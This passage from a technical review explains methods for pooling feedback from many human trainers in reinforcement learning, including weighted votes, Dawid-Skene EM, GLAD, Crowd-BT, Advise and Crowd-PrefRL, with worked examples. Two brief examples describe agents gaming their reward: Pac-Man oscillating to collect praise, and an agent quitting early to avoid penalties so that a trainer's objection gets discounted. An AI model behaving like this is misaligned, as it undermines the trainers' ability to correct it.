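A trainer who is right 50% of the time is equally likely to vote for A whichever clip is better, so their vote gets a weight of log(1), which is zero. Below 50%, the weight is negative, so a vote for A counts as evidence for B. It takes six trainers with 60% accuracy to outvote one with 90% accuracy.

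*The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues, 2025) credits Nitzan and Paroush with showing in the early 1980s that a suitably weighted vote makes the fewest possible errors when each person's accuracy is known. The weights also answer the earlier question of when to listen only to the best of three people. If their accuracies are 60%, 70% and 80%, the first two weights add up to 1.25, less than the third person's 1.39, so the weighted vote always follows the best person. If the accuracies are 65%, 70% and 75%, any two weights add up to more than the third, so the weighted vote is the same as a majority vote.

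Weighting therefore gains nothing when trainers are equally accurate and both answers are equally common. Purificato and colleagues proved more generally that when trainers share one error rate, majority voting is optimal if each answer is correct on a larger share of items than that error rate. Comparisons usually meet this condition, since a developer can randomise which clip appears as A, but searches for rare faults often don't. Suppose 5% of an agent's runs contain a fault and three trainers are each right 80% of the time. If two of them report a fault in a run and the third doesn't, there is only a 17% chance that the run contains a fault.

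### Dawid and Skene's method

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to estimate the error rates behind patient records when nobody knew the patient's true response. Their method estimates the answers and the error rates together:

1. Guess the probability of each answer from its share of the votes.
2. Score each trainer by the average probability that the trainer's answers are right.
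3. Turn the scores into weights and recalculate the probability of each answer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Statisticians call this loop expectation-maximization, or EM. Each round either raises the probability of the observed votes under the model or leaves it unchanged. Dawid and Skene described the method as "slow but sure".

The following example uses Ana, Ben and Cleo again, this time with unknown accuracies and only five pairs of clips. Cleo skipped pair 5, and Ana and Ben disagreed on it, so a majority vote is tied.

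| Pair | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Chance Ana is right, at the start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | 100% | 96.6% | 99.0% |
| 2 | B | B | B | 100% | 96.6% | 99.0% |
| 3 | A | B | A | 66.7% | 90.5% | 99.1% |
| 4 | B | A | B | 66.7% | 90.5% | 99.1% |
| 5 | A | B | – | 50% | 65.5% | 88.2% |

Ana's score in round 1 is the average of her starting probabilities, (1 + 1 + 0.667 + 0.667 + 0.5) / 5 = 76.7%. Ben gets (1 + 1 + 0.333 + 0.333 + 0.5) / 5 = 63.3%, and Cleo's four answers average 83.3%. Their weights are 1.19, 0.55 and 1.61. On pair 3, Ana and Cleo choose A and Ben does not, so the net weight in favour of A is 1.19 + 1.61 − 0.55 = 2.25. Converting this back into a probability with 1 / (1 + exp(−2.25)) gives 90.5%.

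Round 2 repeats the calculation with the new probabilities. Estimated reliability rises to 87.9% for Ana and 93.5% for Cleo, and falls to 49.3% for Ben, which gives him a weight of −0.03. His vote now hardly counts, so pairs 1 and 2, on which all three agreed, are no more certain than pairs 3 and 4. Ana's answer wins on pair 5 because she agreed with Cleo on other pairs.

If the loop continues, it settles on 100% for Ana and Cleo and 40% for Ben, and the answer to pair 5 becomes certain. Five pairs are far too few to justify that certainty, since two people who only guessed would agree on all four of their shared pairs one time in sixteen. *Learning From Crowds* (Raykar, Yu and colleagues, 2010) allows the developer to add a prior, which works like an imaginary record of earlier answers. If everyone starts with two right answers and one wrong one, a trainer who then gets five out of five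 has an estimated accuracy of 7/8, or 87.5%.

The example gives each trainer a single accuracy. Dawid and Skene's full version gives each trainer a table with the probability of every reply for each correct answer. With this table, we can identify a trainer who calls every run unsafe. That trainer's votes carry no information because they are the same whether or not the run is safe, yet a single accuracy could make the trainer look excellent if most runs happened to be unsafe. The table requires more data, however. As *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) explains, it has L(L − 1) free numbers per trainer for L possible answers (20 for a five-step scale), and it often overfits small data sets.

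The loop can also settle on a poor solution that small changes don't improve, so Raykar and colleagues suggest running it from several starting points. A similar loop can run while an agent is learning, as in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, which used simulated trainers.

### Item difficulty

Dawid and Skene's model treats all items with the same correct answer as equally hard, so a mistake on a blurred clip lowers a trainer's score as much as a mistake on a clear one. GLAD, which Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, introduced for labelling images, also estimates how easy each item is:

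P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−skill × ease))

A trainer with a skill of 1 is right 62% of the time on an item with an ease of 0.5 and 95% of the time on one with an ease of 3. With a skill of 3, the figures are 82% and over 99.9%. A trainer with zero skill is guessing, and one with negative skill is wrong more often than right. The formula has the same form as the choice model for comparisons, with skill replacing rationality and ease replacing the reward gap.

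Whitehill and colleagues tested this addition on 1,000 simulated images, half of them hard, with 50 simulated labellers. GLAD got 4.5% of the labels wrong, compared with 8.4% for Dawid and Skene's method and 11.2% for majority voting. The paper gives the ratio of good to bad labellers as 25 to 1, but it was probably 1 to 25. Good labellers were right on at least 95% of both easy and hard images, so majority voting with 48 of them would almost never have been wrong.

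Ease can't be negative in GLAD, so the model gives any trainer with positive skill at least a 50% chance of being right on every item. It can't represent an item that misleads most competent people, such as a polished wrong answer next to a plain correct one. If nearly everyone picks the polished answer, GLAD will probably give the item the wrong label and rate it as easy.

### Training a classifier at the same time

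Raykar and colleagues added a classifier, a program that learns to predict the answer from the item itself, such as from the shape of a lesion on a scan. Its prediction is added to the sum like another vote. If the classifier gives a lesion an 80% chance of being cancerous, it adds 1.39, as much as a vote for cancer from a trainer who is 80% accurate. In each round, the method retrains the classifier on the current probabilities, scores the trainers and recalculates the answers. If the classifier accepts only definite labels, a lesion with an 80% probability of being cancerous can be entered as ten copies, eight labelled cancerous and two benign.

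On real mammogram data with simulated radiologists, estimating the answers and training the classifier together worked better than estimating the answers first and training the classifier afterwards. Joint training raised the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen cancerous case scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, from 0.921 to 0.972 for the estimated answers and from 0.884 to 0.905 for the classifier.

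A classifier is useful when few people label each item, because it applies information from one item to others. It can also spread errors that many trainers share. Once it has learned to favor longer answers, its predictions lower the estimated accuracy of trainers who don't favor them.

### Comparisons in place of labels

Crowd-BT, from Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, extends the Bradley-Terry model to trainers of unequal reliability. Each item has a score, and each trainer has a number η, the probability of reporting the true preference:

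P(trainer picks A) = η × P(A beats B) + (1 − η) × P(B beats A)

P(A beats B) is the usual Bradley-Terry probability from the two scores. If it is 95%, a trainer with η = 0.9 picks A 86% of the time, one with η = 0.5 picks A half the time, and one with η = 0.1 picks A 14% of the time. Unlike rationality, η limits a trainer's accuracy even when the better option is obvious. Christiano and colleagues' assumption that people answer at random 10% of the time amounts to setting η at 0.95 for everyone, whereas Crowd-BT estimates it for each person. Its algorithm alternates between adjusting the scores and adjusting the η values, holding the other set fixed each time.

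Because all the comparisons depend on one set of scores, trainers don't have to judge the same pairs. In a simulation with 100 items and 4,000 judgements, Chen and colleagues varied how many trainers judged each pair:

| Pairs × judgements per pair | Item pairs in the right order, plain Bradley-Terry | Crowd-BT |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 × 1 | 84.9% | 95.5% |
| 400 × 10 | 80.3% | 89.3% |
| 200 × 20 | 74.5% | 79.3% |

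In all three set-ups, the estimated reliabilities correlated above 0.95 with the true ones. A developer who spreads judgements over different pairs, as advised earlier, can therefore still tell which trainers are reliable, provided the same items recur in different pairs.

### What the estimates need

Estimating reliability without an answer key requires some connection between trainers. If Ana judges only travel bookings and Ben judges only accounts, neither one's answers reveal anything about the other's accuracy. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a model of comparisons similar to Crowd-BT, the connection is sufficient if a chain of comparisons links all the items and a chain of shared pairs, in which the two options differ in quality, links all the trainers who aren't merely guessing. A shared reward model can also link trainers who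 have no pairs in common, because fitting one person's comparisons changes its predictions for another's. This worked in the paper's simulations, but the proof doesn't cover it.

Each trainer also has to answer enough items for their reliability to be estimated well. Even with a full answer key, the estimated accuracy of someone who is right 80% of the time has a standard error of 9 percentage points after 20 answers and 4 after 100. Without a key, the uncertainty is larger. Weighting trainers by estimates based on a handful of answers can be worse than weighting them equally.

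Like majority voting, these estimates need trainers' errors to be mostly independent. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) sets out Dawid and Skene's assumptions: each trainer's error rates stay constant, and given the correct answer, one trainer's errors don't help predict another's. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls the model "a simplified version of reality" but says it has been very useful. Raykar and colleagues note that independence can fail in radiology, because nearly everyone recognises an advanced cancer. Agreement on such easy cases can make trainers look more skilled than they are on the hard ones.

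Copying distorts the estimates more. Suppose Ana is right 90% of the time, while Ben and Cleo are each right 70% of the time but use the same chatbot and always give the same answer. Ben and Cleo agree with each other 100% of the time and with Ana 66% of the time. The formula at the start of this section then estimates that Ben and Cleo are right 100% of the time and Ana 66%, even though all three are better than chance.

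### When the majority is wrong

In a hypothetical case, a physician and two laypeople judge five pairs of answers about drugs. In four of the pairs, the wrong answer is longer and more polished. The physician is right on all five pairs. Both laypeople pick the polished answer in those four pairs, so they are right only on the fifth.

| | True accuracy | Estimate in round 1 | Estimate in round 2 |
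|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 100% | 46.7% | 25.7% |
| Each layperson | 20% | 73.3% | 89.1% |

The starting guesses favour the polished answers by two votes to one, so the physician scores only (1 + 4 × 0.333) / 5 = 46.7%. Because this is below 50%, her weight is slightly negative. After round 1, the probability that the polished answers are right rises from 67% to 90%. By round 2, the physician's votes count strongly against the answers she chose, even on the fifth pair, where both laypeople agreed with her. A majority vote would have got the same four pairs wrong, but these estimates also label the physician as an adversarial trainer, so a developer who used them to decide whom to keep would dismiss her.

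Something similar could happen with the news summaries Narayanan studied, where five crowdworkers agreed with one another but not with three experts. An algorithm that pooled all eight would probably have given the crowdworkers more weight.

In simulations, the estimates can reverse abruptly as the mix of trainers changes. Hosseini and colleagues' method recovered the right direction in all 200 trials with three reliable trainers and one adversarial trainer, but never with one reliable trainer and three adversarial ones. In pools of ten, the outcome depended mainly on whether reliable trainers outnumbered adversarial ones, and trainers who guessed made little difference. The method succeeded when it started with equal trust scores for all trainers and neutral scores for all items, but with large random starting scores it recovered the right direction in only 36% of the trials with three reliable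 trainers.

Chen and colleagues saw the same reversal with simulated trainers whose average accuracy was 33%. Plain Bradley-Terry put 17.1% of item pairs in the right order. Crowd-BT, the more sophisticated method, managed only 10.9%, so its ranking was closer to fully reversed. When they set each trainer's starting reliability from five pairs with known answers, Crowd-BT reached 89.7%.

### Gains over majority voting

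These methods usually beat majority voting in their designers' experiments, but by very different amounts.

| Task | Trainers | Majority voting | With estimated reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine or social smile, 160 photographs | 20 real crowd workers | 71.9% correct | 78.1% (GLAD) |
| Reading difficulty of 491 documents | 624 real crowd workers | 67.0% of document pairs in order | 69.8% (Crowd-BT) |
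| Breast MRI, 75 lesions | 4 real radiologists | AUC 0.937 | AUC 0.944 (Raykar and colleagues) |
| Mammograms | 2 simulated experts, 3 simulated novices | AUC 0.962 | AUC 0.991 (Raykar and colleagues) |
| Mammograms | 1 simulated expert, 7 simulated novices | AUC 0.872 | AUC 0.967 (Raykar and colleagues) |

The largest gain comes from a simulated pool of one expert and seven novices, where equal votes waste the most information. The simulated trainers also behaved exactly as the model assumes, with independent errors and constant accuracy. Gains with real people were smaller. GLAD's six-point gain on smiles amounts to ten of 160 photographs. For the MRI scans, the difference of 0.007 corresponds to about nine of the 1,316 pairings of a cancerous lesion with a benign one, which could easily be chance. The classifier trained on those scans improved more, from an AUC of 0.828 to 0.879.

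Part of the gain on reading difficulty came from using every individual comparison instead of one majority verdict per pair. Chen and colleagues' ranking from majority verdicts scored 67.0%, and fitting plain Bradley-Terry to every comparison raised this to 68.2%. Estimating reliability added only another 1.6 points. The workers on this task were generally good, and Crowd-BT rated about half of them as perfect, so there was little to correct by weighting them.

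Better labels don't always make a better model. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) trained classifiers on simulated crowd votes, with three, five or seven votes per item. Compared with majority voting, labels from Dawid and Skene's method raised one classifier's F1 score (which penalises both missed items and false alarms) by 1.2 to 1.8 points out of 100. For a simpler classifier, the differences were all under one point, because label errors weren't what limited its performance.

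Even a gain of one or two points can be worthwhile, since it requires no extra judgements. Whitehill and colleagues ran GLAD on a million images in about ten minutes, using one core of a processor from that time. The developer has to record who gave each answer, and should check the estimates against a few items with known answers before using a negative weight to reverse anyone's votes.

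## Pooling right-or-wrong feedback on single actions

The methods so far estimate trainers' reliability from a finished set of answers. An agent can also use such estimates while it is still learning, so that each new piece of feedback changes what it does next. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) introduced the Advise algorithm for an agent that already gets some reward from its environment, such as a game score, while people try to speed up its learning by marking single actions right or wrong.

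The older approach turned each mark into a reward, for example +1 for right and −1 for wrong. It is hard to choose the size of these rewards relative to the game's own points, and an agent may collect praise without making progress. When Griffith and colleagues tested this approach, Pac-Man sometimes moved back and forth between two squares until the ghost came near. Advise instead treats each mark as evidence about which action is best.

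### From marks to a choice of action

For each action in each situation, Advise counts the right marks and subtracts the wrong ones. If Δ is the difference and C is the trainer's consistency level, the action's weight is:

(C / (1 − C))^Δ

Dividing each weight by the sum of all the weights gives the probability that the action is best, on the assumption that every situation has exactly one best action. (Griffith and colleagues and *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* print C^Δ times (1 − C) raised to the sum of the other actions' Δ. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* has C^Δ × (1 − C)^(−Δ). The two versions differ only by a factor that is the same for every action, so it cancels in the division.)

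Advise then multiplies these weights by the action probabilities the agent has learned from its environment. In the following example, Pac-Man is at a junction and the trainer has a C of 0.8, so each net mark multiplies or divides the weight by 4.

| Action | Δ | Weight from marks | Agent's own probability | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | +2 | 16 | 10% | 1.6 | 75% |
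| Left | −1 | 0.25 | 50% | 0.125 | 6% |
| Right | 0 | 1 | 20% | 0.2 | 9% |
| Down | 0 | 1 | 20% | 0.2 | 9% |

Three marks are enough to switch the agent's choice from left to up. They would have less effect later in training, when the agent's own probabilities are more extreme.

Griffith and colleagues compared Advise with three methods that convert marks into rewards or similar values, using simulated trainers and very small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. A score of 0 matches an agent that gets no marks, and 1 is the best possible. When every action got a correct mark, Advise scored 0.77 on Pac-Man and 0.45 on Frogger, against 0.58 and 0.16 for the best of the other methods. When half the actions got marks and 80% of the marks were correct, Advise scored higher on Frogger (0.22 against 0.09) but lower on Pac-Man (0.13 against 0.25). When only a tenth of actions got marks, or when marks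 were right only 55% of the time, Advise never scored below −0.01, while one of the other methods fell to −2.87. The comparison favoured Advise somewhat, because it received the true value of C, the probability that a mark is correct, while the other methods kept settings tuned for perfect marks.

A developer usually won't know C. When the true value was 0.8, assuming 0.55 made the marks nearly useless, while assuming 1 sped up learning in both games. Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating C can lead to a worse policy, especially when marks are rare. Overestimating C is much more dangerous when the trainer is usually wrong, because the agent then relies heavily on bad advice.

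### Several trainers

In *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez extended Advise to a pool of trainers. Each trainer has a separate C, and the algorithm multiplies the trainers' weights together. The resulting odds are the same as those used by the best weighted vote.

Take a situation with two possible actions, which the agent's own experience rates as equally good. Four trainers mark one of them:

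| Trainer's C | Mark | Effect on the odds that the action is best |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | right | × 9 |
| 0.8 | wrong | × 1/4 |
| 0.6 | wrong | × 1/1.5 |
| 0.3 | wrong | × 7/3 |

The pooled odds that the action is best are 9 × 1/4 × 1/1.5 × 7/3 = 3.5 to 1, or 78%, even though three of the four trainers marked it wrong. The first three marks alone give odds of 1.5 to 1, or 60%, and the fourth trainer's "wrong" raises the probability to 78%. If the developer had assumed a C of 0.8 for every trainer, the odds would have been 1 to 16, or about 6%.

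The agent's experience can still outweigh the pooled feedback. If it favoured the other action by 7 to 1, the combined odds would be 1 to 2. The probability also depends on the number of actions. With four equally likely actions and no marks on the other three, the same marks would give the action a probability of 3.5/6.5, or 54%.

### Estimating C while the agent learns

Yamagata and colleagues estimate C with a loop like Dawid and Skene's, but the agent's own experience takes the place of the other trainers' votes. If P is the current probability that an action is best, the estimate from one trainer's marks on that action is:

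C = (P × right marks + (1 − P) × wrong marks) / all marks

Suppose a trainer has marked one of two actions right three times and wrong once. If the agent's experience puts P at 0.9, the first estimate of C is (2.7 + 0.1)/4 = 70%. The algorithm uses this estimate to update P, then uses the new P to update C, and repeats until C settles at 75%. If P starts at 0.1, the same marks lead to a C of 25%. If P starts at 0.5, C stays at 50% and the marks have no influence.

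The environment's reward therefore resolves the ambiguity in Ana, Ben and Cleo's agreement rates. If an agent keeps losing after following Ana's advice, that is evidence that she is usually wrong.

The algorithm averages the estimates over the actions the agent takes. It gives more weight to situations where the trainer has left many marks and where the agent's estimates of future reward have moved far from their starting value of zero. Estimates made early, when the agent knows very little, therefore have a small effect on the average.

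Because this method checks each trainer separately, a confused majority can't make a good trainer look unreliable. But the method depends on the environment's reward being right. Suppose an agent has learned to quit a game early to avoid negative rewards. A trainer who marks quitting as wrong disagrees with the agent's experience, so the estimate of that trainer's C falls. If it falls below 0.5, the algorithm will treat the objection as a recommendation to quit. Yamagata and colleagues suggest that when a trainer's estimate is low, the developer should check the reward and the rest of the set-up as well as the trainer.

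### Eight trainers on Pac-Man

Yamagata and colleagues tested the pooling method on a five-by-five Pac-Man grid, where winning added 500 points, losing subtracted 500 and each step subtracted one. They first trained a program until it always won. Eight simulated trainers then compared the new agent's actions with that program's choices. Each trainer marked about 20% of actions, and their consistency levels (C) were evenly spaced from 0.2 to 0.9. The estimates of C for all eight trainers converged to the true values. The new agent learned faster than both an agent without marks and one that assumed a C of 0.8 for every trainer. These results are averages over 200 runs of 2,000 games.

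If the eight levels were 0.2, 0.3 and so on up to 0.9, the average trainer was right only 55% of the time. But the average value of a mark, measured by (2p − 1)², was 0.22, the same as for a mark from someone who is right 73% of the time. Much of the pool's value comes from knowing which trainers are usually wrong and reversing their marks.

The simulation also made it unusually easy to recover from errors. Each simulated mark was drawn independently, so a trainer who marked an action wrongly on one visit would probably mark it correctly on others. Real people tend to repeat their mistakes, and Advise doesn't allow for this. If a trainer with a C of 0.9 marks the same action as right three times, Advise multiplies the odds that it is right by 729. If all three marks come from one mistaken belief, they should count for little more than a single mark, which multiplies the odds by 9.

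### Asking about uncertain actions

Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez made two changes in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*. One is to estimate C with variational inference, which keeps a range of plausible values for each trainer instead of a single best guess. The algorithm alternates between updating these ranges and updating its estimate of which actions are probably best. All the trainers' marks now contribute to that second estimate, so the algorithm judges each trainer against the other trainers and the agent's own experience. A group of trainers who share an error can therefore affect how the algorithm rates everyone else, although the environment's reward still counteracts this.

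Every trainer starts with an imaginary record of 90 correct marks and 10 incorrect ones. This keeps the estimates steady when marks are scarce. If a trainer's first ten marks all look wrong, the estimate falls only from 90% to 82%. But it also makes bad trainers slower to detect. Even if the algorithm could tell exactly which marks were correct, a trainer with a C of 0.3 would have to give 200 marks before the estimate fell to 50%, and until then the algorithm would treat the bad advice as good. When the true C is known, using it directly works better than estimating it, as Erskine and colleagues found on Pac-Man.

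The other change is that the algorithm chooses which actions people see. After each game, it calculates how likely each action the agent took was to be the best one available, then asks about the most uncertain ones. Part of this calculation uses the agent's estimate of each action's future reward and the number of times it has tried the action. Suppose two actions have estimated values of 10 and 8, and a single try has a typical error of 10. After four tries of each, there is a 61% chance that the first action is better. After 100 tries of each, the chance is 92%, so there is less reason to ask.

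Shannon entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty, peaks at a probability of 50%, but an agent with no information assigns 25% to each of four possible actions. Erskine and colleagues therefore rescale the probability before calculating the entropy. With four actions, the entropy is then 1 at 25%, 0.81 at 50% and 0.22 at 90%.

### Separating the two gains

Erskine and colleagues compared an agent that received no feedback, one that received feedback on randomly chosen actions, and one that received feedback on the most uncertain actions. The difference between the first two is the gain from feedback, and the difference between the last two is the gain from choosing which actions receive it.

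Four simulated trainers gave feedback in the games, with consistency levels of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. In Taxi, the agent collects and delivers passengers, and in Frozen Lake it has to reach a goal without falling through holes in the ice. The blood-glucose task used a simulator of type 1 diabetes that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of some preclinical trials. The agent chose among six insulin doses, and five trainers judged its choices, with consistency levels of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3. The game scores in the table are areas under the learning curve, where higher means faster learning. The glucose figures are the percentage of time in the healthy range over all of training.

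| Task | No marks | Random actions | Uncertain actions | Gain from marks | Further gain from choosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 546.9 | 632.0 | 660.8 | 85.1 | 28.8 |
| Taxi | 201.3 | 209.2 | 209.8 | 7.9 | 0.6 |
| Frozen Lake, open map | 0.0 | 32.9 | 34.8 | 32.9 | 1.9 |
| Frozen Lake, easy | 0.2 | 38.3 | 38.6 | 38.1 | 0.3 |
| Frozen Lake, medium | 0.0 | 31.4 | 35.1 | 31.4 | 3.8 |
| Frozen Lake, hard | 0.0 | 19.1 | 26.4 | 19.1 | 7.3 |
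| Glucose, child | 36.7% | 49.5% | 54.4% | 12.8 | 4.9 |
| Glucose, adolescent | 45.7% | 69.6% | 75.6% | 23.9 | 6.0 |
| Glucose, adult | 60.6% | 80.4% | 88.6% | 19.8 | 8.2 |

Most of the improvement came from having marks at all. Choosing which questions to ask accounted for 20% to 30% of the total gain on Pac-Man, the hardest Frozen Lake map and the glucose task, and for about 10% or less elsewhere. On Frozen Lake, the agent learned with marks but learned almost nothing in 1,000 games without them.

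Erskine and colleagues think that choosing questions helps most when success depends on a few critical decisions. The harder Frozen Lake maps force the agent through narrow gates, where a wrong step ends the game. On an open map, several actions may be equally good, so the agent can be uncertain which to take even when the answer doesn't matter. Their results fit this explanation, except that the gain was slightly smaller on the easy map than on the open one.

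The experiments don't show how much pooling contributed, because none of the agents in the table learned from the 90% trainer alone or from a plain majority vote. By the (2p − 1)² rule, that trainer provided about half of the information in each pool. A developer with a similar mix of people might have done nearly as well by asking the best trainer more often.

Choosing which actions to ask about would probably help less with real people. A simulated trainer is equally accurate on every action, but people often find it hard to judge the same actions the agent is uncertain about. If they are right 90% of the time on ordinary actions and 65% on uncertain ones, a mark on an uncertain action carries only about a seventh as much information, which could easily cancel the benefit of asking about it.

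### When the environment gives almost no reward

If the environment rarely gives a reward, the agent can't tell from its experience which trainers are reliable. *MTIRL* (Guo, Norman and Gerding, 2022) presents a method for this case, which pools the right-or-wrong marks on an action and gives the agent a positive or negative reward based on the result. It therefore returns to the older approach of turning feedback into reward, which Advise avoids.

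Every trainer starts with a trust score of 50%. At that level, multiplying odds gives no answer, so the method begins with a vote. If four trainers mark an action right and one marks it wrong, the vote gives 80% for right and 20% for wrong. The gap of 0.6 is the size of the update, which raises trust in each of the four to 62% and lowers trust in the fifth to 38%. As evidence accumulates, the method shifts from voting towards multiplying odds. The early votes determine who gains trust, so Guo and colleagues have to assume that more than half of the trainers are better than chance.

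The test of the pooling step used 1,000 yes-or-no questions and 50 simulated trainers, each of whom answered about a tenth of the questions. Multiplying odds from the start was less stable because early trust scores were unreliable. The combined method was the most accurate in almost every setting, and its lead over voting grew as the trainers' accuracy varied more. Plain voting did slightly better when all trainers were equally accurate and right less than 75% of the time.

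Guo and colleagues also tested ways to choose which actions to ask about again. On a ten-by-ten grid with five trainers, their agent stored the pooled mark for each action and was more likely to repeat the question when the trainers' answers left that mark uncertain. This usually produced a better policy than asking only once, with slightly more questions. It also did better than asking about every action every time, which took around ten times as many questions and sometimes replaced correct marks with incorrect ones.

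### Marks from real people

All the pooling experiments above used simulated trainers. The closest test with people is *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015), in which 26 campus volunteers played Pac-Man for five minutes, then watched recorded games and marked the moves. Cederborg and colleagues assumed a C of 0.7 and used a version of the formula that allows several actions to be good. They trained a separate agent on each person's marks instead of pooling them.

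| Source of marks | Average score, first board | Average score, second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Program that knows one winning strategy | 444 | 372 |
| People | 462 | 413 |

People's marks improved the score two to three times as much as the program's did. The program marked any move that differed from its own strategy as wrong, even one that also led to a win, whereas people accepted several ways of winning. Simulated trainers can therefore be worse than people as well as better. Assuming that there is only one best action is also a weakness, because a person who approves of two good moves will seem to be wrong about one of them, and the estimate of their C could be unfairly low.

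The volunteers left about 30% of moves unmarked. Agents learned faster when the algorithm treated unmarked moves as good, even when volunteers had been told that leaving a move unmarked would mean Pac-Man could have done better. However, the recorded moves were better than random ones, so treating all of them as good would also have helped. The result may therefore not carry over to an agent that is playing badly.

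People also change their standards as an agent improves. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked Mechanical Turk workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal by the shortest route without crossing certain squares. The dog's behaviour was fixed in advance so that it did badly, acceptably or well in the first two rounds, then took the same acceptable but indirect route in the third. Workers rated the first step of that route on a scale from −50 to 50. The average rating was +9.8 among those who had seen the dog do badly, −18.3 among those who had seen it do acceptably and −10.8 among those who had seen it do well.

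The workers seem to have been rewarding improvement, which is a sensible way to teach. Advise would treat some of their marks as errors, because it assumes that a mark depends only on the situation and the action. It would also keep adding early praise for a mediocre action to later criticism of it, even though the trainer had applied a different standard each time. If most trainers changed their standards in this way, pooling feedback from more of them would not solve the problem.

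A single C per person has a similar weakness. Suppose a trainer is right about 95% of ordinary moves but only 20% of critical ones, and a tenth of the moves are critical. The average is 87.5%, so each mark multiplies the odds by 7, even on critical moves, where the trainer is usually wrong. Yamagata and colleagues propose estimating C separately for groups of situations, which would address this but leave fewer marks for each estimate.

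### Larger problems

Advise and its extensions to many trainers keep a table of the right-or-wrong marks given to each action in each situation. This works in a small game, and Erskine and colleagues made it work for blood glucose by sorting readings, meals, active insulin and time of day into a few hundred combinations. An agent that prepares company accounts will almost never encounter exactly the same situation twice, so most entries in the table would be empty.

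In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz replaced the table with a neural network that can apply marks to similar situations. They tested it on a simulated two-jointed arm with one simulated trainer whose C the algorithm already knew. Averaged over 100 random choices of training settings, correct marks improved the area under the learning curve by 16% compared with no marks. Marks that were 75% correct improved it by 4% and marks that were 60% correct reduced it by 2%, but neither difference was statistically significant. After Wei and colleagues tuned the settings, the gains were 35%, 15% and 6%, though the last was still not statistically significant. Tuning requires repeated training runs, which are expensive if people have to supply new marks each time.

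This lack of human testing is common in research on learning from feedback. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites Muslimani and Taylor's review of algorithms published between 2012 and 2024 that learn from people's preferences. Researchers had tested fewer than half of these algorithms on anyone but themselves. For pooled marks on single actions, a useful next experiment would be to give real trainers a task with a known best action, then compare their pooled marks with the best trainer's marks at the same total cost.

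## Pooling comparisons of an agent's behaviour

An agent that almost never meets the same situation twice needs feedback that carries over to new situations. A reward model provides this because it can score behaviour that no trainer has seen. Most research on training reward models with feedback from many people uses comparisons of short clips. A developer can combine the trainers' answers on each pair of clips into one label before fitting the reward model, or fit the model to the separate answers and estimate the trainers' reliability at the same time.

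### Weights from a table of agreement

Crowd-PrefRL, which Chhan and colleagues designed, combines the answers first. It borrows a technique that Parisi and colleagues published in 2014 for merging the outputs of several classifiers. An answer counts as +1 if the trainer picks clip A and −1 if the trainer picks clip B. The program then calculates the covariance of every two trainers' answers. If A and B are equally often the better clip, this is simply 2 × agreement rate − 1. For Ana, Ben and Cleo, who were right 90%, 60% and 80% of the time in the earlier example, the table is:

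| | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Ben | 0.16 | 1 | 0.12 |
| Cleo | 0.48 | 0.12 | 1 |

If the trainers' mistakes are independent, each entry off the diagonal is the product of two trainers' values of 2p − 1, which are 0.8 for Ana, 0.2 for Ben and 0.6 for Cleo. The table's leading eigenvector should be roughly proportional to those three values, because it is the list of numbers whose products, after scaling, best reproduce the whole table. Each number becomes the weight of that trainer's vote, and the sign of the weighted sum is the pooled answer.

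The diagonal entries distort the weights somewhat, because everyone agrees perfectly with themselves. With only three trainers, the weights are in the proportions 1, 0.50 and 0.98, when they should be 1, 0.25 and 0.75. With 15 trainers, the matrix has 210 entries off the diagonal and only 15 on it, so the distortion is much smaller. Even without this distortion, the weights would differ a little from the best possible ones, as Ana's vote would count 4 times as much as Ben's rather than the 5.4 times given by the log-odds rule. However, the calculation takes only a few lines of code, has no settings to tune and doesn't depend on a starting guess.

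The table has the same ambiguity as the earlier agreement rates, because multiplying an eigenvector by −1 gives another eigenvector. Chhan and colleagues therefore assume that more than half of the trainers agree on what the agent should do.

They tested the weights on simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15 trainers, with 100 random crowds of each size. The trainers compared clips of a two-legged robot learning to walk. Their rationality β ranged from 0.1 to 10, some gave slightly more weight to the end of a clip, and some made accidental errors. Most trainers were wrong on 15% to 40% of pairs. The weighted vote made fewer errors than a majority vote in about 90% of the crowds, usually by 0 to 4 percentage points, and beat the best single trainer in nearly all crowds. The gain was larger when the trainers' error rates varied more, but crowd size made little difference.

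To test whether better labels produce better agents, Chhan and colleagues trained agents on three simulated movement tasks, using labels from two crowds of 15. They chose one crowd because its weighted votes were about 4 points more accurate than its majority votes. Agents trained on that crowd's weighted votes collected more reward in all three tasks than agents trained on its majority votes. In the other crowd, the two kinds of label were about equally accurate, and the agents' results were closer together. A 4-point advantage is at the top of the usual range, so weighting would probably help less with a typical crowd. But small improvements may add up, because a more accurate reward model early in training leads to better clips for trainers to judge later.

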